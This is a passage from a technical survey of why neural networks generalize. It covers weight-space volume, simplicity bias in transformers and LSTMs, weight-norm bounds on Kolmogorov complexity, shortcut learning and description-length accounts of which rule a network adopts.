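Buzaglo and colleagues showed why this probability can be high in a large network. Suppose a small network with w neurons per layer computes the target, and the large network has W neurons in each of D layers. The large network computes the same function if part of it copies the small network's weights and the connections into that part from the spare neurons are zero. The remaining weights can take any value because they don't affect the output. This fixes only about w·W·D of the roughly W²·D weights. If w is 10 and W is 1,000, 99% of the weights are free,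 so a very large number of weight settings compute the target.

Their proof requires weights that take only a limited set of values, since a weight that can be any real number has no chance of being exactly zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the argument to continuous weights. Each weight in the small network may now vary slightly, and the proof measures how much variation it can tolerate before its function changes. If the small network has d layers, the error rate of a randomly drawn fitting solution is at most roughly

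w · d · W · D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. A similar bound holds if an adversary corrupts some of the labels, provided there are few of them compared with n.

These guarantees are too weak to explain the experiments in detail. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product w·W·D is 100,000, so the bound is uninformative for a training set of 16 images. It also gets weaker as W grows, while SGD often improves with width. But the proofs connect volume with a kind of simplicity, because they guarantee a larger minimum share of the space to a function that a narrower network can compute. A function that needs a wider network could still take up more space if many unrelated weight settings compute it.

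### Counting weight settings by accuracy

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the volume hypothesis on larger training sets, using methods from molecular simulation. They estimated how much of the weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, the test performance that took up the most volume at low training loss was at least as good as that of carefully tuned SGD. They call this a high-entropy advantage, because entropy in physics is the logarithm of such a volume. According to the published version (2026), the advantage is larger in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

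These results seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the difference, so they tested networks on 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with all ten classes. Guess and check would take too long even on the smallest set, because a function picked at random has a 10⁻³⁰ probability of labeling all 30 images correctly.

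They restricted each weight to +1 or −1 to make the counting manageable. Their base network had one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 neurons and N = 75,958 weights, so there are 2ᴺ possible networks. Let g(A, Q) be the number of these networks that label A training images and Q test images correctly. The volume hypothesis predicts that most networks that label every training image correctly have a Q close to what SGD achieves.

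Pakman and colleagues estimated g with the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists invented to count the states of a material at each energy. The algorithm takes a random walk through the weight settings. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights, usually between three and nine, and calculates the new accuracies A′ and Q′. It accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

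The walk is therefore more likely to move to rare combinations of accuracies than to common ones. If g were correct, this preference would offset the larger number of networks with common combinations, and the walk would visit every combination equally often. Suppose a thousand times as many networks score 60% as score 70%. An unweighted walk would spend a thousand times as long at 60%, so equal visits require giving each network at 70% a thousand times the weight of each network at 60%.

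Since g is unknown at the start, the algorithm gives every combination the same value. After each step it multiplies the current combination's value by a factor of about 2.7, which makes the walk less likely to return there. Once the visits are spread almost evenly, it replaces the factor with its square root and starts counting again, repeating this until the factor is practically 1. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once on overlapping ranges of accuracy and swapped networks between them. The longest run took 645 hours.

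The estimated number of networks that fit the training data peaks sharply at one test accuracy, so one chosen at random would almost certainly score close to that peak. The table compares this peak accuracy with the average SGD result on the same kind of binary network. The "deeper" network has an extra convolutional layer, and the "wider" one has 128 hidden neurons instead of 64.

| Test accuracy in %: random sampling / SGD | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
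|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.8 |

For the base network on MNIST, SGD's lead over random sampling shrinks from 27.4 percentage points to 11.7 and then to 6.7 as the training set grows from 30 to 600 examples. Blind guessing among the ten classes scores 10%. With 30 examples, random sampling gains 18.5 points over guessing and SGD adds another 27.4, so the optimizer contributes more than the architecture. With 600 examples, random sampling gains 65 points and SGD adds only 6.7.

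SGD still beat random sampling in all 18 comparisons, and its lead shrank mostly between 30 and 300 examples. From 300 to 600, the gap grew by about a percentage point in three of the six rows, although SGD's results varied by several points between runs. Whether the gap narrows also depends on the optimizer and the measure. Gradient descent that uses all the training examples at every step reached 88.5% accuracy with 600 examples on the base network. Random sampling made about 1.7 times as many errors as this method with 30 examples and about 2.2 times as many with 600, so the advantage of training grew by that measure. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%.

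Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data is scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulates. The findings of Mingard and colleagues fit this pattern: using 10,000 images, they found that the Gaussian process and SGD agreed more closely as the training set grew. But nobody has followed a single network from training set sizes where SGD does far better to those where Yang and colleagues found that random sampling does better. The experiments also differ in the type of weights, the number of classes and the method of estimation, so data size is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. The effect of width differs between experiments too. In five of the six comparisons, random sampling did one to two and a half points better with the wider network, while Peleg and Hein found almost no change.

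### Does a trained network remember where it started?

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD did much worse when the starting weights were too large. Das, Beneventano and colleagues studied this effect in larger networks in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026). They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network, on CIFAR10 with 25 different scales of starting weights, and measured the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales. A large difference means that the trained network still depends on its starting weights.

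With plain SGD, a low learning rate (the size of each step) and batches of 128 images, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. All the networks got more than 99.5% of the training images right. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed the difference in test accuracy. Under the same conditions, Adam, AdamW and Muon, optimizers that adapt their steps to the gradients, reduced the difference to between 4 and 5 percentage points.

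Das and colleagues argue that forgetting depends less on the number of passes than on the accumulated effect of the random noise in the steps. For SGD with batch size b and learning rate ηₖ at step k, they measure this effect as

T = (1/b) Σₖ ηₖ²

Larger batches also mean fewer steps per pass, so for a fixed number of passes T is proportional to η²/b². The results follow this rule quite well. A learning rate of 0.001 with batches of 16 gives nearly the same T as a rate of 0.01 with batches of 128, and the accuracy differences were 22.8 and 23.8 points. Raising both learning rates tenfold multiplies T by 100, and the differences fell to 9.7 and 8.1 points. Training for 5,000 passes multiplies T by only about 17, which helps explain why the longer training made so little difference.

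Explicitly penalizing large weights also makes SGD's result depend less on its starting point. With a well-tuned recipe that combined this penalty with a high learning rate, momentum and altered copies of the training images, the difference was zero and test accuracy was 94.2%. Developers usually train with such recipes, so the strong dependence under plain SGD is not typical of practice.

The result of training can stop depending on the scale of the starting weights and still reflect the bias of the architecture. These networks use batch normalization, which rescales their internal signals to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before it by a constant should hardly change the function. The networks therefore started with similar priors over functions at every scale, and the differences in accuracy must come mainly from what SGD did afterwards. Losing the dependence on starting scale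 also doesn't show that training samples from the posterior. A random sample wouldn't depend on the starting weights, but neither would the output of a method that always returned the same function.

### Why accuracy is not simplicity

The volume hypothesis is about how well networks generalize, while simplicity bias is about which functions they compute. Pakman and colleagues count all the networks with a given accuracy, whichever functions they compute. A network that scores 75% on 10,000 test images gets 2,500 of them wrong, and there are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose those 2,500. The same count g(A, Q), with a peak at 75%, could come from a few simple functions that each fill a large region or from an enormous number of complicated ones that each fill a tiny region.

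Whether a network generalizes well also depends on the target. If someone changed the correct labels of the test images, different weight settings would count as good, even though the networks themselves had not changed. Pakman and colleagues therefore call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation of generalization. They see the volume of good settings as a consequence of simplicity bias. Simple functions fill more of the weight space, so if the target is simple, the functions that generalize well also fill more of it.

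So a large volume of accurate networks is evidence of simplicity bias only if the correct labelling is simple. Mingard and colleagues tested this connection more directly on MNIST, using the close-neighbour measure of simplicity from their later image experiments. Simpler labellings had a higher posterior probability and fewer errors.

SGD's lead over random sampling is also not evidence against simplicity bias. Peleg and Hein found that SGD leaves more room between the training images and the decision boundary, so its labels are less sensitive to small changes in an image. This lower sensitivity is itself a kind of simplicity, and they suggest that on easy tasks a bias towards simpler solutions helps SGD make up for the added complexity of deeper networks. SGD may therefore favour simple functions even more strongly than random sampling does, though perhaps by a different standard of simplicity.

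Test accuracy doesn't show whether training an imitator is more likely to produce a faithful copy or a stand-in, which is the comparison that matters most. The test images in these experiments come from the same collections as the training images, so both could get equally high scores on them. Researchers would have to compare the probabilities of the two under the optimizer that the developer actually uses.

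## Transformers and the question of what counts as simple

The experiments described so far used plain layered networks and image classifiers. Large language models use a different architecture, the transformer, which processes a whole sequence together and lets each position use information from the others. A rule that is simple for one architecture may not be simple for another.

Parity is a good test because it has a very short description, yet many networks struggle with it. In the version researchers use most, a lamp's state depends on whether an odd number of k particular switches are on, and the learner must find which switches matter. With 40 switches and four relevant ones, there are 91,390 possible sets, so about 17 bits are enough to identify the right one. Each example rules out about half of the remaining sets, so a learner that could check them all would need only a few more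 than 17 examples.

Training by small weight changes is much less efficient, because partial progress barely reduces the error. A network that had found three of the four switches would still predict no better than a coin toss. For gradient-based methods, the number of computational steps grows at least as fast as n to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of switches.

### Sensitivity

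Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured simplicity by sensitivity, the probability that flipping one randomly chosen switch changes the output:

S(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with switch i flipped) ]

Here x is a random setting and i is a random switch. For the lamp with three switches, copying the first switch has a sensitivity of 1/3, following the majority has 1/2, and parity has 1, the maximum. A random function has a sensitivity of about 1/2. A parity over k of n switches has k/n, because only those k switches affect it.

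Sensitivity and Kolmogorov complexity can rank the same two rules in opposite orders. The parity of all 40 switches has a shorter description than the parity of four hidden ones, because the description doesn't have to specify which switches matter. But its sensitivity is 1, compared with 0.1 for the hidden parity.

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on both rules, using 30,000 examples. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 switches, while the transformers struggled to fit it at all. The transformers generalized well on the hidden parity, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong, while the LSTMs fitted every training example but scored about 50% on new ones.

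One possible explanation is that each architecture did better on the rule that takes fewer of its own basic operations. A machine that reads one switch at a time can compute full parity with just two memory states, "even so far" and "odd so far", but for the hidden parity it also has to keep track of its position. Theorists often compare transformers to circuits of logic gates, and a circuit for the parity of four inputs is smaller than one for 40.

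The difference was also present before training. When Bhattamishra and colleagues drew weights uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity. LSTMs had higher sensitivity, though still below the 1/2 of a random function. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, both types had low sensitivity and the gap was narrower. The researchers then trained both on 1,000 strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose in both but ended lower in the transformers.

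In "Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions", Bhattamishra and colleagues do not think that low sensitivity directly explains why transformers learn hidden parities. They could not get transformers to generalize when only five of 100 bits were relevant, and transformers and LSTMs performed similarly when the strings varied in length. On two collections of film reviews, the transformers did not consistently have lower sensitivity than the LSTMs after training.

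### Which components produce the bias

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the source of the bias in a network's components. They gave networks random weights and recorded the output at each point of a regular grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by the frequency of the waves needed to reproduce it, the order of the polynomials needed, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

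ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped neurons, complexity rose steeply as the weights grew or the network got deeper, which fits the tanh experiments of Mingard and colleagues on Boolean functions. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, reduced complexity or kept it stable. Both are common in transformers. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, increased complexity, while the network's width had no effect on it.

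Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias is a property of particular designs and that one can build a network with a bias towards almost any level of complexity. They also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It could be trained like any other, but it was practically useless because it had no bias. Two networks with the same complexity score could produce visibly different kinds of pattern, so the score doesn't fully describe what an architecture favours.

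### Hidden parities in two architectures

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares a small transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plain type of network used in the seven-switch experiments. The paper lists at least six rival definitions of a simple feature, including low frequency, few linear pieces in the decision boundary, and being learnable by a small model. Paren avoids choosing among them by using parities and measuring difficulty by the number of switches, d. Half of the switches are relevant, so there are 12,870 possible rules for 16 switches and 705,432 for 22.

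Both models had three layers or blocks, and Paren averaged at least five runs for each setting. In the first experiment, training lasted at most 10,000 steps of 256 examples each. With 8,000 training examples, both models reliably learned parities of up to 16 switches. With 80,000, the MLP learned parities of up to 22 switches, while the transformer got worse. When every example was new, the transformer failed beyond 10 switches. Paren then repeated the transformer runs with the number of steps proportional to the size of the training set, so the model saw each example about 320 times. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on parities of 18 switches.

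| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test accuracy in % | Steps in proportion: training / test accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 / 53.7 | 81.7 / 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 75.7 | 86.7 / 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 / 54.9 | 79.2 / 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 / 50.1 | 100 / 100 |

With 8,000 examples, both budgets are 10,000 steps, so the difference between 75.7% and 70.5% roughly indicates how much the results vary between sets of runs.

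The low test scores in the first column of results have two different causes. With 2,400 examples, the transformer fitted almost all the training data by some other rule, which makes it close to a stand-in. With 80,000, it learned nothing, even about the training data, so optimization failed. More steps fixed this at 18 switches. But at 22 switches, the transformer reached a training accuracy of 90.4% on 24,000 examples and only 77.1% on 240,000, even with ten times as many steps. Paren concludes that varied data slows the transformer's training on parities, but does not claim that it lowers the accuracy the model could eventually reach.

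Where they succeeded, both models found the right rule from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible settings of 16 switches. Description length explains this result better than sensitivity does. A parity over half the switches has a sensitivity of 1/2, the same as a typical random function. A network that memorized the examples and answered "off" everywhere else would have a sensitivity of only about 0.11, so a preference for low sensitivity alone would have favored memorizing. But the memorizing solution needs a far longer description than the parity does.

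Paren also made some examples contradict the rule, and the transformer coped better than the MLP with this noise but worse with large parities. In another experiment, the input contained one parity that always gave the right label and five smaller ones that were right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both models fitted about 99.9% of the training data, yet they struggled to use the perfect parity once it had 10 or more switches, or 14 when the weaker parities had only two each. Given a constant supply of new examples, the MLP improved at every size, while the transformer often did worse.

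The models in these comparisons differed in more than architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP. It also had a lower learning rate and two standard safeguards against overfitting that the MLP lacked, which may explain some of its tolerance of noise. But size does not explain the transformer's trouble with large parities. An MLP with about 2,000 weights learned parities of 18 switches from fresh examples, while a transformer with about 40,000 weights struggled with parities of eight.

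### When the inputs contain errors

Paren's finding that transformers tolerate noise seems to conflict with the title of an earlier study, *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026). In that study, the noise is in the inputs. A rule f determines the label from the switches' true setting, and then each switch is misreported with probability p. The learner sees the misreported setting with the correct label, and it is tested on whether it can recover f well enough to label accurate settings.

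Input errors can change which rule predicts best. Suppose a lamp is on only when all four switches are on, and each switch is misreported 20% of the time. Even when all four are reported on, the chance that they really are is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the best prediction is always "off". A learner that minimizes its error therefore learns a constant function, which is wrong when all four switches really are on.

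Parity is an exception, and so is the majority of an odd number of switches. For these rules, applying the rule to the misreported setting is already the best prediction. That explains why transformers did well on them. On hidden majorities, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. For most other rules the best prediction from noisy inputs is a different function, usually with lower sensitivity. Peters and colleagues proved that for a random function of many switches its average sensitivity is about

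(1/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

With p = 0.2 this gives 0.34, compared with 0.5 for the original function.

In a further experiment, transformers were trained on 3,200 random rules, each depending on a few of 10 switches, with error rates of up to 30%. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs, but they recovered the original rule only when it was nearly the same as the best predictor for those inputs. An imitator trained on a flawed record of the situations its teacher faced could fail in the same way, matching the record almost perfectly while following a different rule from its teacher's.

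This failure could happen without a simplicity bias, because the wrong rule fits the noisy data better. To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues searched for a rule that fitted almost as well as its best noisy predictor but had higher sensitivity. In the rule they chose, the lamp is on when exactly three or four of eight relevant switches are on. With 20% errors, the best predictor is "on for two, three or four", but it is only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate. The transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule, while the LSTMs memorized the training data and learned neither.

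When the researchers added a reward for sensitivity to the training objective, transformers could learn the original rule, but only if the reward had about the right strength. This is fairly direct evidence that the bias affected which rule the transformers learned, but it comes from one specially selected function, and the effects depend on error rates that may be higher than those in natural data. At error rates below about 10%, the original rule was usually also the best predictor under noise.

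### Small weights and short programs

The experiments leave open whether any standard training method favours short programs in general. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection for weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all the weights a little at each step. For a function f, Musat considers every network of a certain type that computes f and takes the one with the smallest weights. The theorem relates their total size to the function's Kolmogorov complexity K(f):

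min Σᵢ |θᵢ|ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)  as K(f) → ∞

Each weight θᵢ is a multiple of a fixed step δ. The power p is at least 1, and p = 2 gives the usual penalty on squared weights. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The smallest possible non-zero weight has size δ and adds exactly 1 to the left-hand side, so the sum is roughly the number of non-zero weights.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A program that describes a network with N non-zero weights has to list their locations. Each location takes about log₂ N bits and each value takes a fixed number, so the program needs about N · log₂ N bits. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a large weight matrix. A small circuit reads the pattern, and an interpreter in another part of the network runs the program.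 The circuit and the interpreter add weights too, but their share of the total approaches zero as the program grows.

The theorem applies to looped transformers, which run the same block repeatedly and gain an extra position of memory at each pass. This allows them to carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. A standard transformer that runs once through its layers cannot, although one that writes out intermediate steps can.

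The limit is also far beyond programs of a million bits. For a program of that length, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, while the storage pattern in Musat's proof would use about 375,000. The parities in Paren's experiments take only around 20 bits to specify beyond the general definition of parity, so the theorem implies nothing about them.

The result concerns the smallest weights that could compute a function, not the weights that training finds. A network trained with weight decay may stop at a solution with much larger weights. Musat shows that the best possible solution to the training objective would compress the data almost optimally if the weight penalty has the right strength for the task, but leaves the training process for future work.

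The result does not carry over to random weights either. As looped networks with independently drawn weights get larger, the number of non-zero weights either grows without limit or stays finite. In the first case, networks with small total weight become vanishingly rare, and in the second, almost every network produces no output. Musat therefore thinks common ways of drawing random weights are unlikely to reproduce a preference for short programs in these networks, so the prior P(f) and the effect of weight decay need separate evidence.

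### Short in which language?

Musat's theorem holds for any standard programming language, because switching languages changes description lengths by at most a constant, which becomes negligible in the limit. That constant may still affect which of two particular rules counts as simpler. Sterkenburg argues that the choice of language is a more fundamental problem, because every predictor favours short descriptions in some language. There is always a language that gives the shortest descriptions to the functions a predictor assigns the highest probability, even if everyone would call those functions complicated.

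A finding of simplicity bias is therefore informative only if the researchers chose the measure independently of the network. The Lempel-Ziv results on small networks meet this condition, because the compression method was designed for other purposes. Sterkenburg calls those results interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating the network's preference as approximating a universal standard of simplicity. In this view, the useful question is which kinds of data suit a network's particular bias.

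Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that any preference can be redescribed as a preference for simplicity. They illustrate the difficulty with a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. The function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious rule is f(x) = x, which gives 0 for 0. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits all three points, and it gives 9 for 0. Counting the alternatives does not explain why straight lines are the better family. The first rule is one of only 361 straight lines, while there are 130,321 rules of the cubic form. But the second rule also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x².

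Their answer is to measure length relative to everything the learner already has access to, which they call its information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but its title is enough to specify it for someone who has memorized the play. They prove that another predictor can do much better than their ideal one only if the other predictor's code contains information about the data that the ideal one lacks. This gives a reason to use one language over another. But their ideal predictor cannot be computed, and they leave open whether the bias in real networks extends to short programs in general.

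The choice of language matters most when two rules have nearly the same length. If a rule's complexity can differ by up to c bits between languages U and V, switching from U to V may make one rule c bits longer and another c bits shorter, which changes the gap between them by 2c. Suppose that in U a stand-in takes 1,000,000 bits and a faithful copy takes 1,000,005. If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, the stand-in is 32 times as likely. Now let c be 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. That is about a thousandth of either program's length but 200 times the gap between them. In V, the stand-in could still be shorter, or the faithful copy could be shorter by as much as 1,995 bits.

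More training data does not remove the problem as long as both rules fit it, because Bayes' rule then leaves their relative odds unchanged. To predict which rule a network will learn, one would need to know the rules' lengths in the network's own "language" to within a few bits, and that language changes with training. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model's vantage point includes its training data, or the resulting weights. If such a model can reuse what it has learned, it may need only a few bits to specify a rule that an untrained network would have to build from nothing.

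## Shortcut learning: when a simpler rule fits the training data

A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data by using something that merely accompanies the intended feature. Barnes gives an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. A model learns dog breeds from labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow, then must label photographs where some huskies are on grass. One rule that fits the training data is that huskies are large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs. Another is that any picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. A person would choose the first rule, but Barnes thinks a network's architecture probably doesn't favour it.

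A network that learned the second rule would mislabel a husky on a lawn when used in place of the person who labelled the photographs. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have built datasets that fit two known rules to see which one a network learns.

### A digit and a vehicle in one image

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made 50,000 training images, each by joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a picture of a vehicle from CIFAR10. Images in one class combined a zero with a car, and those in the other combined a one with a truck. A network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy, so the vehicles alone were nearly enough to identify the class.

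After training, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, which should make a network's answers worse only if it uses that half. They tested four standard image networks that all scored 100% on ordinary test images. Replacing the digit reduced the networks to guessing, while replacing the vehicle changed neither their answers nor their confidence. For example, they still confidently put a zero joined to a truck in the car class.

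The training images don't show that the vehicle is the intended feature, so the networks made no mistake that the data could reveal. If the labels had come from a system that used only the vehicles, each of these networks would be an imitation of that system. In the same way, a student model trained on a teacher's labels can learn a rule that differs from the teacher's.

Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. They made artificial examples, each a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to predict the label perfectly.

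Networks of several types used only the first number. One network still used only the one simple feature when the researchers gave it 249 complex features as well. When they removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy, so a lack of capacity or data doesn't explain why the networks had ignored them.

In another experiment the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while the other features, now with seven bands each, were still always right. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and the replacement test showed that they relied entirely on the simple feature. Yet they got 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples right, so they must have fitted most of the examples where the simple feature was wrong one by one, without learning anything that helped with new ones. Shah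 and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and none helped.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the digit-and-vehicle experiment with a small four-layer network and found the same reliance on digits, even with the newer optimizer Muon. Yunis then trained a series of networks on the same images, barring each one from using the three strongest input directions in every weight matrix of the networks before it. In the early rounds, swapping the digits between classes made almost every answer wrong, while swapping the vehicles made no difference. In late rounds, swapping the vehicles produced error rates above 70%. So the later networks could learn from the vehicles once the easier rule was blocked, although their error on ordinary test images also rose. On a larger image task,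 the method did about as well as training several networks from different starting points.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary data. As Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, researchers use partly artificial images for these experiments because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real-world shortcuts also tend to be simple.

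### What an exception costs

In the digit-and-vehicle images, the two rules never disagreed. When they do disagree, a network can keep the shortcut only by treating some examples as exceptions, which take space to describe. The minimum description length principle makes the comparison between rules precise by choosing the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting both the rule and the corrections it needs. Such a description is called a two-part code. Quinlan and Rivest (1989) applied the principle to machine learning in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

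Suppose someone answers yes or no to 1,000 examples using a rule that takes 60 bits to describe. A shortcut takes only 40 bits but gets k of the examples wrong. To recover the right answers, one needs the shortcut and a list of the examples where its answer has to be reversed. There are C(1000, k) ways to choose k examples out of 1,000, so the total length is

40 + log₂ C(1000, k)

| Exceptions | Bits to list them | Shortcut plus list | Shorter description |
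|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | shortcut, by 20 bits |
| 1 | 10.0 | 50.0 | shortcut, by 10.0 bits |
| 2 | 18.9 | 58.9 | shortcut, by 1.1 bits |
| 3 | 27.3 | 67.3 | true rule, by 7.3 bits |

If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, the shortcut starts out about a million times as likely as the true rule. With two exceptions it is only about twice as likely, and with three the true rule is about 160 times more likely. The example ignores the bits needed to state how many exceptions there are. Including them could change the result for two exceptions, where the shortcut is only about one bit shorter than the true rule.

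Examples on which both rules agree have very little effect on which rule gives the shorter description. With a million examples and no exceptions, the shortcut is still 20 bits shorter. The number of examples matters only because picking out an exception from a longer list takes more bits. The true rule gives the shorter description once the shortcut has four exceptions among 100 examples, three among 1,000 or two among a million. A developer who wants an imitator to learn the 60-bit rule would therefore gain more from three examples on which the rules disagree than from a million on which they agree.

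Real networks don't have to follow this accounting. Shah and colleagues' networks still relied on the simple feature when it was wrong 5% of the time. At that rate, there would be about 50 exceptions in every 1,000 examples, and listing them would take about 280 bits. A programmer could describe the thresholds of a seven-band feature in far fewer. Either the complex rule takes many more bits to encode in a network than in a program, or training doesn't find the shortest overall description.

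### Simplicity bias as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether a two-part code could predict which feature a network would use. Their rules give probabilities instead of definite answers, so they don't need a separate list of exceptions. For a predictor p and a dataset D, the total length is

J(p, D) = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

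L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor. The sum is the number of bits needed to record the labels y, given the inputs x and the predictor. A label takes one bit if the predictor gave it a probability of one half, and almost none if the predictor gave it a probability close to one.

The first term is a fixed cost, while the second grows with the number of examples, N. Averaged over possible datasets, the best predictor is the one that minimizes

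L(p) + N · D(p)

where D(p) is the average number of bits per label that p wastes compared with the true probabilities. A simple but inaccurate predictor therefore wins on small datasets, and a complex but more accurate one eventually overtakes it. Setting the two totals equal gives the size at which they switch:

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

Suppose the complex rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 75% of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.81 bits per label, so the complex rule gives the shorter total description after about 1,230 examples. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, this takes about 2,130 examples. If the shortcut is always right, it has no errors to correct, and no amount of data will favor the complex rule.

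To test the theory, Marty and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained small networks to tell whether each digit was five or more. In the first experiment, the digit's shape always predicted the right answer, and its colour predicted it 75% of the time. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more images relied on shape.

In the second experiment, the shape matched the label only 85% of the time. Colour was useless by itself because its meaning was reversed in half of the images, but a column of pixels at the edge showed which meaning applied. The column contained one of 100 patterns, 50 for each meaning. A network that memorized all the patterns could combine them with colour to label those images perfectly, though it could fail on images with unfamiliar patterns. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied mainly on shape, and with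 more data they switched to the patterns. More data got rid of a simple shortcut in the first experiment, but in the second it led networks to replace a fairly simple, reliable rule with a complicated and fragile one.

To predict when these switches would happen, the researchers needed a value for L(p), which they estimated from how quickly a network learned each feature. They scrambled the other features, trained new networks on larger and larger samples, and measured how well each one predicted the examples that came next. If pᵢ is the predictor available before example i and p_N is the final one, the estimate is

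L(p_N) ≈ Σᵢ [ log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

This measure adds up the extra bits needed to encode the labels before the network has finished learning. A feature counts as simple if the network learns it from a few examples.

Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the dataset sizes at which the networks switched features and the sizes the theory predicted. Networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from shape later when there were more patterns. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump because each of its candidate predictors uses only one kind of feature.

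L(p) comes from the network's own learning speed, so the researchers didn't have to choose a programming language. The result therefore shows that the speed at which a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are available, but not that networks favour programs that are short by some independent standard. This is useful, but so far it has been shown only for networks with two hidden layers and very simple images. Each estimate requires training many networks from scratch, which would take a lot of compute for larger models.

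### How many disagreements are enough

In ordinary datasets, the examples that contradict a shortcut are often rare. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied two such datasets. In one, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. In the other, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. The researchers gave rare groups extra weight in training and measured each model's error on the group it classified least accurately.

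On the celebrity photographs, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the images in its worst group. Networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60% of theirs, although their average accuracy was higher. These larger networks labelled the blond men in the training data correctly without learning to recognize new ones.

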